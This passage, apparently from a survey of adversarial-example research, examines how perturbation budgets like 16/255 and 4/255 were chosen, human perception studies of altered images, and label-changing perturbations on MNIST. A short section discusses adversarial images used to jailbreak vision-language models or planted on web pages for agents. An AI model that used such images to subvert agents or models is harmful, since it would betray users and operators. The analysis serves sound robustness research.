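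Random budgets make it harder to compare methods later. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) repeated the contest's procedure, including the random draw, and reran the winning attack. The result differed from the official score, and the paper attributes the gap to the randomness of the budgets. A fixed budget avoids this problem. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) tested against the contest's top defences on 1,000 images from its development kit, and fixed the budget at 16/255, which it calls the "competition distortion bound". The contest had used four budgets, of which 16/255 was the largest and 60% above the average.

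### Defences at 16/255

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, applied the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues to ImageNet, using 53 machines for about six days. They added a penalty that pushes the network to give similar raw scores to an image and its attacked copy. They reported 27.9% accuracy under attacks of up to 16/255 by an attacker with full knowledge of the network, compared with 3.9% for PGD training alone and 1.5% for the earlier network of Kurakin and colleagues.

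They described changes of limited l-infinity size as a simplified task, chosen because it suits benchmark evaluations, and used the budget to make results comparable. They expected realistic attackers to use methods that are hard to describe with any norm.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released model at the same 16/255 but with up to 1,000 steps instead of the default 20. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and to 0.1% when they let the attack aim for any wrong class. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the finding but replied that their published figures came from different models that they had not released.

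Researchers trying to break defences had a reason to use smaller budgets, because an attack that succeeds at 4/255 also counts at 8/255 and 16/255. A smaller budget therefore makes a successful attack more impressive, but a successful defence less so. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked two published ImageNet defences at 4/255, which they noted was stricter than the limit in the original papers, and reduced the accuracy of both to 0%. One was the denoising method behind the winning contest entry, which had averaged 95.3% against attackers who knew nothing about the defences.

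In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) kept the budget at 16/255, following the test protocol of Kannan and colleagues. They justified the number by its difficulty, calling it "a challenging case for defenders on ImageNet", and did not mention the viewer. Elsewhere they say that adversarial changes are either invisible or look like noise that does not stop people from recognising the picture. This is the weaker justification, which requires only that the label stay the same.

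They trained at 16/255 on 128 GPUs, which took about 52 hours for their larger baseline network. Their best network was 55.7% accurate against a ten-step attack and 42.6% accurate against a 2,000-step attack. A network based on the same method won the defence track of CAAD 2018, with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers. Two of the method's designers, Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille, had been on the team that came second in 2017.

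In the two full-knowledge tests, the attacker had to make the model assign each image to one randomly chosen wrong class. Kannan and colleagues had defended this rule by arguing that ImageNet contains many near-identical categories, so an attacker who accepts any wrong answer can succeed by changing the prediction from one dog breed to another. But the rule makes the attacker's task much harder, and it made a budget of 16 look more manageable than it was.

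### Qin and colleagues' objection

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) dropped that rule and let the attack aim for any wrong class, from 20 random starting points. They tested the two 16/255 networks published by Xie and colleagues, one with denoising and one without, and their own network, trained to respond almost linearly to small changes in the input. They repeated the comparison at 4/255 with networks trained for that budget.

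| Training method (ResNet-152) | 4/255: unaltered images | 4/255: under attack | 16/255: unaltered images | 16/255: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| Adversarial training with denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| Local linearity | 72.7% | 47.0% | 51.2% | 6.1% |

The denoising network that had kept 42.6% accuracy against targeted attacks kept 7.5% here. All three methods did badly at 16/255, and their scores were too close to rank. Qin and colleagues used the first 1,000 images of the test set, so the best and worst methods differed by 14 images.

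They suspected that 16/255 was too large, so they looked at the altered pictures. Their example is the first image in the ImageNet validation set, which shows a bobsled. After an attack at 16/255 on their own network, the kerb on the right had disappeared, and faint images of other things had appeared on the white background. They wrote that 16/255 had "become the norm" for ImageNet, and argued that the budget was not supposed to allow changes like these, which affect what people see.

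A budget of 16/255 is large enough for both effects. A white background has the value 255, and the attacker can lower any part of it to 239, which produces a pale grey shape at about 6% contrast. The attacker can also erase features that differ from their surroundings by 32 levels or fewer, by raising the darker side and lowering the lighter side by up to 16 levels each. With a budget of 4/255, the attacker can erase differences of at most eight levels and draw on white at only about 1.6% contrast.

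The objection seems to contradict Kurakin and colleagues, who saw only slight noise at the same 16 levels. Both observations can be right, because Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary network, while Qin and colleagues attacked one trained to resist attacks. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, Qin and colleagues found that changes that fooled a poorly trained network, with 0% accuracy under a strong attack, looked like random noise, while changes against a more robust network did not. A robust network ignores most patterns that mean nothing to people, so the attacker has to use meaningful ones. The budget limits how much each pixel value can change, but not whether the changes together form something recognizable.

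Their evidence about human vision is one photograph that they inspected themselves. It shows that a 16/255 change can alter an image's visible content, but not how often this happens or how many people would notice.

### How 4/255 became the classifier standard

The usual budget for classifiers seems to have moved from 16/255 to 4/255 without any single decision. Athalye and Carlini had used 4/255 to make their attacks more convincing. Qin and colleagues' headline result was 47% robust accuracy at 4/255, and they presented 16/255 mainly as a problem. The 2017 competition had also made 4/255 familiar, as the smallest of its four budgets.

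The smaller budget also gave researchers a more useful test. At 4/255, Qin and colleagues' method led the other two by more than seven percentage points, a gap that did not appear at 16/255. The test was about as difficult as CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where their best network scored 52.8%. Training for 16/255 instead of 4/255 also lowered their method's accuracy on unaltered images by more than 21 points. These are good reasons to use 4/255 in a benchmark, but none of them depends on what a person can see.

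The RobustBench leaderboard then adopted 4/255. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that describes the leaderboard, uses this budget for every ImageNet classifier and measures accuracy on a fixed random sample of 5,000 validation images, because running computationally demanding attacks on all 50,000 is not feasible. Models may use any input resolution, which the paper treats as a design choice like the network's architecture. The budget is the same at every resolution because the l-infinity limit applies to each pixel value separately.

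That argument explains why two models with different resolutions get the same budget, but it would support 2/255 or 8/255 just as well. It also leaves out how resolution affects the attacker. A 299×299 image has 1.8 times as many values as a 224×224 image, so by the linear estimate of Goodfellow and colleagues, the same 4/255 could shift a model's output 1.8 times as much.

### Why transfer attacks kept 16/255

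In a transfer attack, like the one Papernot and colleagues ran against MetaMind, the attacker builds adversarial images on one model and uses them against another. Much of the work on these attacks grew out of the 2017 competition, where attackers had no access to the defences. Researchers who reuse the competition's images, defences and published scores have a reason to keep its largest budget.

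Transfer is also harder than a direct attack, so small budgets produce few successes to study. Kannan and colleagues tested both kinds of attack at budgets up to 16/255. Their network with plain PGD training kept 3.9% accuracy against attackers with full knowledge of it and 36.5% against attackers without that knowledge. In the competition, the best attack that could cause any wrong answer fooled the defences 78% of the time, while the best targeted attack, which had to cause a chosen wrong answer, succeeded only 40% of the time. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* doubled the budget to 32/255 for its targeted tests.

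Both reasons concern the attack and the convenience of comparison, as did the 2016 remark that attacks already succeed at 16. A person looking at the picture cannot tell whether the attacker had access to the model. If invisibility justifies the limit, 16/255 cannot be acceptable for a transfer attack and too large for a direct one, unless the two kinds of attack produce changes that look different. They may, since changes built on ordinary networks tend to resemble noise, but the budget does not measure the pattern of a change.

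For the same reason, a transfer success rate at 16/255 and a robust accuracy at 4/255 measure different threats. The transfer attack can change each pixel value four times as much, but robust accuracy is measured against an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

### Images for vision-language models and agents

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Some systems built on these models, called agents, also take actions based on the image, such as clicking on a web page. Applying an ImageNet budget to these systems also carries over an assumption about who is looking at the image.

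The threat model for classifiers assumes that a person might also inspect the image, so the attacker needs to keep the change small. But a user who wants a chatbot to break its own rules supplies the image himself, and the model's operator may never look at it. He has nobody to deceive and could change every pixel completely, so invisibility gives no reason for a limit of 16/255 or any other size.

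Other attackers have an audience, but may not need to hide the alteration from it. Kurakin and colleagues, in their account of the competition, gave the example of spam on social media, where the sender alters an image file to get it past an automatic filter. People must be able to read the advertisement, but it can look grainy. When someone plants an altered picture on a web page for an agent to find, a strange picture could give the attack away if the site's owner or the agent's user might look at the page. If the agent works unattended, there is nobody to notice the picture.

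A small budget can still be useful in research on these models. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the picture or write a message across it, and a successful attack would show how the model treats the new content. A budget of a few levels keeps the original picture largely intact, so the experiment tests how sensitive the model is to small changes. This is a reason to have some limit, but it doesn't determine how large the limit should be.

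The claim that a small change preserves the right answer is also harder to apply to a model that answers questions, because the same budget can be safe for one question about an image and too large for another. A classifier has one label per photograph, and the correct label for a photograph of a bobsled stays the same if the kerb disappears, but a person may ask a vision-language model about the kerb. Suppose a white page with the value 255 has pale lettering with the value 240. An attacker with 16 levels can raise the letters to 255 and erase them, which changes the correct answer to "what does the note say?" but not to "what is this a picture of?" With 4 levels, the attacker can raise the letters only to 244 and lower the page only to 251, so the lettering is fainter but still there.

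## Whether people can see the change

From the start, researchers called adversarial changes invisible. Goodfellow and colleagues described the differences in the earliest ImageNet examples as "indistinguishable to the human eye". Kurakin and colleagues accepted that people might notice a small noise at 16/255, and Papernot and colleagues claimed only that altering digits did not affect human recognition of them. These claims concern different abilities, so we can infer little about one from evidence about another.

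### Four meanings of "imperceptible"

The word can mean any of four things:

- Comparison: a person who sees the altered image next to the original cannot tell them apart.
- Detection: a person who sees only the altered image does not notice any alteration.
- Suspicion: a person may notice grain or odd colours, but sees no reason to think that someone tampered with the image.
- Recognition: a person still names the object correctly.

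Suppose a bank's software reads handwritten digits from scanned cheques, and an attacker with the MNIST budget of 0.3 alters a white 7 on a black background. The attacker raises about half of the background pixels from 0 to 76, in irregular patches. The difference is obvious next to the original. A clerk who sees only the altered scan will notice the grey patches, because the other digits have a plain background, and will probably wonder where they came from. But the clerk will still read a 7, because the ink stays at 179 or above, far brighter than any patch. The change is therefore imperceptible only in the sense that people still recognize the same digit.

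An image can also fail a side-by-side comparison with the original but pass every other test. For example, few people would notice that a holiday photograph had been slightly darkened unless they had the earlier version beside it.

Which sense of seeing the change matters depends on who is looking. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) points out that the usual reason for keeping changes small assumes that an inspector removes suspicious items before they reach the classifier. The inspector rarely has the original for comparison, so detection and suspicion matter most.

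### Tests that asked people to name the object

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues ran an early human test of adversarial images. Their attack on MNIST turned selected pixels fully white, so its budget was the number of pixels it could change. Successful attacks changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. The researchers recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

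Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues tested whether people could still recognize digits that an attack had altered. Participants correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits, 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels (112) changed, and 71% of those with more changed. The researchers concluded that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", but they never asked participants whether a digit looked altered, and a few dozen white dots on a black background are not hard to see.

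Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, also asked people to name the object, but chose this test deliberately. They doubted that direct questions about similarity would give useful answers, because two pictures can be alike in many ways. They showed the originals to one group and altered versions to other groups. If the groups named different objects, the pictures could not be similar.

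They recruited 399 people in the United States through Prolific, another online service. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing among ten categories, and took about six minutes, or at most 14 seconds per image. Because the images were thumbnails, each appeared at its original size and at two and four times that size.

Sharif and colleagues ran a CIFAR-10 study with 99 people and an l-infinity budget of 0.1, about 25 levels. They made two sets of altered images by attacking the same robust network, which Mądry and colleagues had trained. They steered one attack towards high structural similarity (SSIM), a formula that compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two images, and the other towards low structural similarity. People correctly named 91% of the originals, 79% of the high-similarity images and 36% of the low-similarity ones. With an l2 budget of 6, the corresponding figures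 were 93%, 89% and 57%.

Both altered sets had the same l-infinity budget, so the budget cannot explain why people recognised more than twice as many objects in one as in the other. People recognised fewer objects in both sets than in the originals, so even the careful version of the attack was perceptible enough to impair recognition.

These results do not carry over directly to 8/255, because Sharif and colleagues tested a budget about three times as large. They took the value 0.1 from Goodfellow's CIFAR-10 experiment, where it probably meant only about 13 levels, roughly half of what they tested. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at smaller budgets. They also say that testing whether people recognize an image does not show whether the change is conspicuous, and give the example of airport security staff who must spot a person in disguise.

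### Tests with the original in view

Sen and colleagues measured the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can see, in three ImageNet photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat) at 299 by 299 pixels. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change one step at a time and stopped when the picture first looked different. They could return to the original at any time and worked at their own pace, taking 33 minutes on average for 34 trials.

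Four of those trials were attention checks, in which a picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. Sen and colleagues discarded the answers of 26 of the 68 participants because they failed to stop within two steps of that point on at least one check. Without such a filter, people who click through quickly make any change look harder to see than it is.

Eight of the ten patterns changed chosen values by the same number of levels, raising dark values and lowering bright ones. The table gives the median point at which the remaining 42 people noticed the change.

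| Picture | What changed | Values changed | Noticed at (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | A central square of 101 × 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | The whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |
| Panda | 96 scattered pixels, all three colours | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 57.5 |
| Cat | A central square of 101 × 101 pixels | 30,603 | 12 |
| Cat | A central rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels | 288 | 35 |
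| Cat | Pixels around the eyes, red only | 288 | 37 |
| Cat | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 62 |

A budget of 8/255 allows either of the first two changes to the panda. At that size, the typical participant would see the altered square but miss the change to the whole picture, even though the whole-picture change is three times as large in l2 norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

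The other two patterns came from attacks on an ordinary Inception v3 network. People noticed the FGSM pattern on the panda when the average change per value was about four levels. FGSM changes nearly every value by the same amount, so this is close to a budget of 4/255. People needed more than twice that change to notice the whole-picture shift.

The cat results rule out every pixel norm as a match for human vision. Two patterns that change the same number of values by the same number of levels have the same size in any norm. If a norm matched human vision, people would notice both patterns at the same point, but the red pixels around the eyes became visible at 37 levels and the scattered ones only at 62. Structural similarity and distances inside a neural network did not fit people's answers either. Of the norms, the 3-norm, which adds up the cubes of the changes, came closest, but it still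 left large differences between patterns.

A budget of 8/255 also excludes some changes that people cannot see, even though it allows the visible square on the panda. When only the red value of a single pixel changed, many participants noticed nothing and gave up, even at 128 levels, 16 times the budget.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw et al., 2020) compared kinds of attack by having workers on Mechanical Turk judge pairs of images. The pairs covered seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The five existing kinds were l-infinity, l2, changes made through JPEG compression, small spatial distortions and recolouring. Laidlaw and colleagues designed the other two, which they limited by LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal response to each image.

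Researchers plotted the share of correct judgements people made against each attack's success rate on a network trained to resist that attack. Among the five existing kinds, l2 attacks fooled the networks most often for a given degree of visibility. The researchers used the same data to set limits for different kinds of attack at roughly equal visibility. This is a more direct way to choose a budget than copying a number, but the result depends on the pictures and the people judging them.

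Two smaller tests used pairs at the standard l-infinity sizes. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people rated the difference in 31 pairs, with the original on the left, as imperceptible (1), perceptible but not annoying (2), or annoying (3). The mean rating stayed below 2 for budgets from 1 to 8 levels and rose above 2.5 at 16 and 32. A mean below 2 does not show that the change was invisible, because the mean would be 1.9 if nine in ten people rated the difference 2 and the rest rated it 1.

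*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes adding noise to portraits so that image generators cannot learn a person's face from them. People who protect their photographs this way want them to look unchanged, so visibility matters in itself. Volunteers saw 30 pairs of high-resolution faces at each budget and tried to pick the altered face in each pair. They did no better than chance at 4/255 but were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255, which is what would happen if they saw the noise in about one pair in five and guessed on the rest.

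### Tests with one image at a time

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed bird photographs to 330 people recruited through Prolific and asked whether each had been altered. The photographs were 224 by 224 pixels and came from CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species. Each participant judged 50 images, which were ten photographs in five versions each, one unaltered and the others attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

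People almost always missed the smallest changes. They noticed most of the images altered at 4/255 and over 80% of those altered at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka concluded that changes of 8/255 may be too noticeable for the attack to count as truly successful, and argued that small budgets are more dangerous wherever a human operator might catch the problem.

Several features of the test made detection easier than it would be in practice. The instructions included an example altered at 8/255, so participants knew what to look for. They also saw each photograph five times and could compare versions from memory. Four out of five images were altered, so a person inclined to answer "altered" would score well on the altered images without noticing any change.

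An earlier test on faces gave different results. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), each Mechanical Turk worker judged ten faces as altered, unaltered or impossible to tell. Eleven workers saw each face, and the majority answer counted. For one attack, which estimates the network's gradient by sending it many slightly different images, the majority was right on 47% of faces at a budget of 10 levels, 64% at 16 and 68% at 25. Before the test, workers saw an example of a face altered with a budget of 50, which may have taught them to look for much coarser changes than those in the test.

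The newest results come from attacks on vision-language models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), researchers mixed 25 altered images with 25 unaltered ones and asked ten groups of people to label each. People identified 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. At the smaller budget, they also labeled more of the unaltered images as altered, as people do when they are guessing.

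The same researchers compared four attacks at 16/255. Ten participants saw ten images from each attack and had to select the 20 that looked most altered. The instructions said that exactly half of the images were altered, but all 40 were. Participants selected 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. These percentages are not detection rates, because selecting 20 of 40 images gives an average of 50% however visible the changes are. The test shows only that images from some attacks look much more altered than images from others at the same budget.

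In tests that asked people whether a single image was altered, detection rates at 8/255 ranged from 27.4% to over 80%. The tests used different images, attacks, proportions of altered images and instructions, and the results do not show how much each difference contributed.

None of these tests measured suspicion directly. The closest is a question about realism in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), which tested attacks that change a picture's colours or texture without any pixel budget. The 598 workers saw an altered image and its original together for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the altered image 47.6% of the time for one attack and 43.3% for the other, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. A picture can therefore change by far more than 8/255 and still look almost as natural as the original.

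Tests of this kind are easy to get wrong. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) describes a 13-minute test that excludes colour-blind people, who would overestimate how well an attack is hidden, and requires participants to show on practice pairs that they understand the task. It also warns that an attack whose changes nobody can see may get the same average rating as one that barely convinces the average viewer.

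### Why the same budget looks different from picture to picture

How visible a change is depends on the pixels around it. In a patch of clear sky, neighbouring values may differ by only one or two levels, so noise of eight levels in either direction is the strongest pattern there. In grass, where neighbouring values may differ by 40 levels, the same noise is hard to see. An l-infinity budget allows the same maximum change in both. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) describes an attack that measures how much pixel values vary around each point and hides its changes in the busy areas. The attack sets ε to 1.0, the full range of values, which removes the pixel budget.

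Visibility also depends on the area changed. On the cat, Sen and colleagues found that people noticed the large square at 12 levels but the small rectangle, with about a hundredth of the pixels, only at 35. A 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph has room for a large even patch, but the 101-pixel square would not fit inside a CIFAR-10 image. Judged by area alone, a change of eight levels should be harder to see on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

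Display size can cancel that advantage. On an ordinary monitor with 96 pixels to the inch, a CIFAR-10 image is about 8.5 millimetres wide. Seen from half a metre, noise that alternates from pixel to pixel has about 16 light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. The eye is most sensitive at a few cycles per degree, so much of this noise blurs away. If the viewer enlarges the image four times, as Sharif and colleagues did for one of their three sizes, the same noise has about four cycles per degree and becomes much easier to see, even though the pixel values in the file and the budget are unchanged.

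Visibility also depends on the pattern of the change, and noise-like patterns are not always the hardest to see. In the panda picture, the noise-like FGSM pattern became visible at about four levels, while an even change across the whole picture stayed hidden until 9.5. Geometric changes are a more extreme case. Sharif and colleagues cite two CIFAR-10 pictures that looked much the same to people after being slightly shifted and rotated, although at least one value in each had moved by 0.87 of the full range, or about 222 levels.

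The pattern also depends on the network under attack, as Qin and colleagues' bobsled picture showed, so testing only attacks on ordinary networks can give a misleading idea of what a budget allows.

### Limits set by eye

Many papers set a limit without testing people. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, wanted to replace accuracy at one budget with average accuracy over every budget from zero up to a maximum. They set one maximum at 16 levels because "beyond that the perturbation becomes visible to a human", and another at 30 because beyond that a person would no longer recognise the object. Their evidence is a set of example images from CIFAR-10, attacked at each size. They applied the same limits to CIFAR-100.

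They did separate visibility from recognition, which many papers do not. They argued that a good model should still do reasonably well on an image when the change is visible but the object is recognisable. But the human tests do not support fixed limits of 16 and 30. Sharif's participants recognised 79% of the CIFAR-10 objects after one attack at about 25 levels and only 36% after another, so people can fail to recognise an object well below 30 if the attack is designed for that. The limit of 16 may fit the pictures Bouniot and colleagues looked at, but people saw the square on the panda at six levels.

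Other researchers openly use the budget as a substitute for a definition that is hard to state rigorously. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) define an adversarial example as visually indistinguishable from a natural one. They acknowledge that this definition depends on human perception and is hard to make rigorous, so they adopt the l-infinity limit as "the most popular alternative". They cite Sharif's results as evidence that such distances do not measure perceptual similarity well, but hope that methods developed on this simple problem will carry over to realistic ones.

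Of 32 papers Sen and colleagues surveyed, 27 used pixel norms, and each of those had more than 100 citations. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matches human perception, half used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

### Is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 imperceptible?

People can mostly still recognize the objects in images changed by up to eight levels out of 255. When Sharif and colleagues tried to keep the altered images similar to the originals, people still named 79% of the objects at about 25 levels, and eight levels leave the attacker much less room. People may still misidentify some images at eight levels, since the other attack in the study showed that changes aimed at human viewers can mislead them at the larger budget.

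If the test is comparison, 8/255 does not guarantee that people will miss the change. The attacker may raise the left half of a picture by eight levels and lower the right half by eight, creating a 16-level step down the middle of a plain sky. Each half covers 512 pixels, or 8,192 screen pixels when a viewer enlarges the image four times. That is close to the area of the large square that people noticed on the cat at 12 levels and on the panda at 6. Most real attacks don't produce such a step, but a claim about the budget has to cover every change the budget allows.

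We don't know whether people can detect the noise in a single CIFAR-10 image, because none of the single-image tests used that dataset, and the results on larger photographs disagree too much to settle the question. CIFAR-10 images are already blocky and blurred, which may hide the noise at their original size, but enlarging them may expose it. There is also no evidence on whether people would suspect tampering, and it is hard to say what evidence would count, since nobody inspects CIFAR-10 images for tampering as part of a job.

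Researchers could test detection directly, at little cost, by showing people single CIFAR-10 images at several display sizes, half of them altered at 8/255 by attacks on both ordinary and robust networks. They would also report how often people call the unaltered images altered. Until someone runs this test, the evidence supports only the claim that people can usually still tell what a CIFAR-10 picture shows after it has been altered at 8/255.

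## When the budget changes the right answer: MNIST

If a budget is large enough to change the right answer, adversarial training trains the network to give wrong answers, and a robust accuracy test then counts them as correct. Researchers can check whether this happens on MNIST at 0.3 by asking people to label the perturbed images, because almost anyone can read a digit.

### Sensitivity and invariance

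*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) starts from a labelling oracle, O, which returns the true label of any input. For digits, this is in practice the label people agree on. The oracle can also return a "garbage class", ⊥, for an image with no digit, such as the uniform grey image an attacker can reach at a budget of 0.5.

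Broadly, an adversarial example is any input x* that an attacker makes and that the classifier f labels differently from the oracle O. Nobody can compute O, so researchers usually study something narrower. Tramèr and colleagues define two kinds of failure, each starting from an image x that f classifies correctly and changing it by at most ε.

- In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the classifier's answer changes: f(x*) ≠ f(x).
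- In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label changes and the classifier's answer stays the same: f(x*) = f(x), while O(x*) differs from O(x) and is not ⊥.

The definition of a sensitivity failure omits O(x*), so it assumes that no change within ε alters the true label. Robust accuracy depends on the same assumption.

The networks that collapsed in Sharma and Chen's training runs classified every digit as a 1. No perturbation changes their output, so they have no sensitivity failures, but if an attacker redraws a 1 as another digit, they still classify it as a 1. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, uses a constant classifier like these to argue that researchers should measure invariance alongside accuracy and sensitivity.

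The invariance definition also needs the limit ε. Without it, an attacker could submit an ordinary 8 that the classifier misreads as a 3 and call it an altered 3.

### The smallest change that alters the label

For an image x with label y, Tramèr and colleagues define

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\,\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\,\}$$

The right answer for an MNIST image can change once the budget allows a perturbation that makes people see a different digit. The size of the smallest such perturbation varies from image to image and depends on the norm.

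Suppose x is a white 1 on a black background, and the smallest change that makes people read another digit is a grey bar of brightness 0.4 at the top, which turns the 1 into a 7. Then ε*(x) is 0.4 in the l-infinity norm. Now suppose the original 1 is dimmed from brightness 1 to 0.55. This change is larger, at 0.45, but everyone still reads a 1.

With a budget of 0.35, the box contains neither picture, so a network can be perfectly robust within it and still misclassify the dimmed 1. The box contains both pictures at 0.45, so a network that is robust within it classifies the dimmed 1 correctly but must also classify the 7 as a 1. Robustness can't guarantee the right label for both pictures at any budget, because any box that includes the dimmed 1 also includes the 7.

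Tramèr and colleagues' general condition is that the distance be aligned with the oracle, meaning that for every image x, all images with the same label as x are closer to it than any image with a different label. Where this fails, some harmless change of x is at least as large as ε*(x). A budget below ε*(x) then leaves that change uncovered, while a budget above ε*(x) requires the wrong answer on an image whose meaning has changed.

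The argument is stronger against large budgets than against small ones. If the budget is too small, a robust network may misread the dimmed 1, but it may also read it correctly. A budget that is too large forces a robust network to make a mistake, because the network must keep the same answer even where the right answer changes.

### Why a better distance is hard to build

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that matches human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier, so replacing the l-infinity norm with such a distance is not an easy remedy.

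With an aligned distance, a nearest-neighbour classifier would label every MNIST image correctly using ten stored examples, one of each digit. It gives a new image the label of the closest stored example. That label is always right because every image of the same digit is closer to the new image than any image of another digit.

Conversely, a perfect classifier defines an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not.

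The lemma rules out only a perfect distance. Another distance could misorder far fewer pairs of images than the l-infinity norm does, and a small enough l-infinity budget may contain no label-changing perturbation for most images. But a distance and a budget that together admitted every change that preserves the label and none that alters it would already solve the classification task.

A recent proposal shows where the difficulty reappears. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, call a direction unsafe at x if a long enough step along it changes the true label. They measure a change δ by how far it reaches along the unsafe directions:

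$$d(x,\delta) = \sup_{u}\; \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle,\, 0)}{g(x,u)}$$

Here u ranges over the unsafe directions, ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of δ along u, and g(x, u) is the distance one can travel along u before the label changes. Any change that alters the label scores at least 1, because it has gone at least a distance g in its own direction. A budget below 1 therefore excludes all such changes, though it may also exclude some harmless ones. Computing g exactly requires knowing the true label of every image along the way, which again requires the oracle. Muthukumar and colleagues instead estimate the unsafe directions from training images of other classes.

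### What 40 readers saw

Tramèr and colleagues then searched for label-changing perturbations within the standard MNIST budgets. Their program compares a test digit with training images of other digits, which it may rotate by up to 20 degrees, shift by up to six pixels, shear by up to 20% and resize by up to 50%. It picks the closest match and moves each pixel of the test digit towards it as far as the budget allows. For l-infinity changes, they restricted the search to target digits that had given convincing results, so a 1 always became a 4 or a 7.

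One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then read 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of readers agreed on a label other than the original. All readers gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

| Method | Label changed at 0.3 | Label changed at 0.4 |
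|---|---|---|
| Program (100 digits) | 21% | 37% |
| By hand (50 digits) | 26% | 88% |

With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.4 and lower a white one only to 0.6, so ink the attacker tries to erase stays brighter than any new ink. The easiest way to change a digit is therefore to add a faint stroke and leave the old ones alone, which can turn a 1 into a 7. The clerk in the earlier cheque example still read a 7 because the grey patches were irregular, but the same grey in the shape of a missing stroke can change the reading.

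These percentages are lower bounds on the share of digits whose ε*(x) lies within the budget, because a failed attempt shows only that one method did not find a label-changing perturbation. At 0.4, a person using an image editor succeeded much more often than the program.

The text of the 2019 version gives lower counts for the same experiment. It says that readers agreed on a new label for 14 of the 100 digits altered at 0.3 and agreed that the label had not changed for 74, but the table and introduction give 21% for changed labels. The text and table also disagree on a separate attack that limits the number of changed pixels, with 48 in the text and 55 in the table. The 2020 text uses 55 but keeps the old counts for the other two outcomes, 34 unchanged and 18 without agreement, so its three counts add up to 107.

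Both gaps are seven images, perhaps because the tables count an image as changed when the most common answer was a new digit, even if fewer than 70% of readers gave it. Jacobsen and colleagues used that looser rule to sort images before testing networks on them. If that explanation is right, the program changed 14% of labels at 0.3 under the 70% rule. The 88% figure at 0.4 is safer, because the 2020 text states that at least 70% of readers agreed on the new label.

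Each image also had few readers. Forty people each read 50 altered digits, for a total of 2,000 readings. If these covered all 300 images made by the program, plus those made by hand, each image had fewer than seven readers on average, and one person's answer could decide whether an image passed the 70% rule.

Even with these uncertainties, the results limit the robust accuracy of anyone who reads digits as people do, because robust accuracy counts an answer as correct only if it matches the original label. At 0.4, people changed their answer on 88% of the digits altered by hand, so the limit is about 12%. At 0.3 it is between 74% and 86%, depending on which count one uses. Networks that score above the limit give some answers that people would call wrong.

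The images were designed to change labels, so they are weak evidence about typical attacks. They still matter because a budget covers every change inside it, and min-max training uses the worst one the attack finds. The choice of dataset is a more serious limit. Jacobsen and colleagues say MNIST is typically a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, because its pixels are nearly binary and its classes are well separated. Its empty black background makes a faint stroke easy to read, and 0.3 is a far larger change than 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision dataset on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large budgets. They expect the same trade-off to affect other vision tasks once strongly robust networks exist for them.

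### Robust networks and human readers

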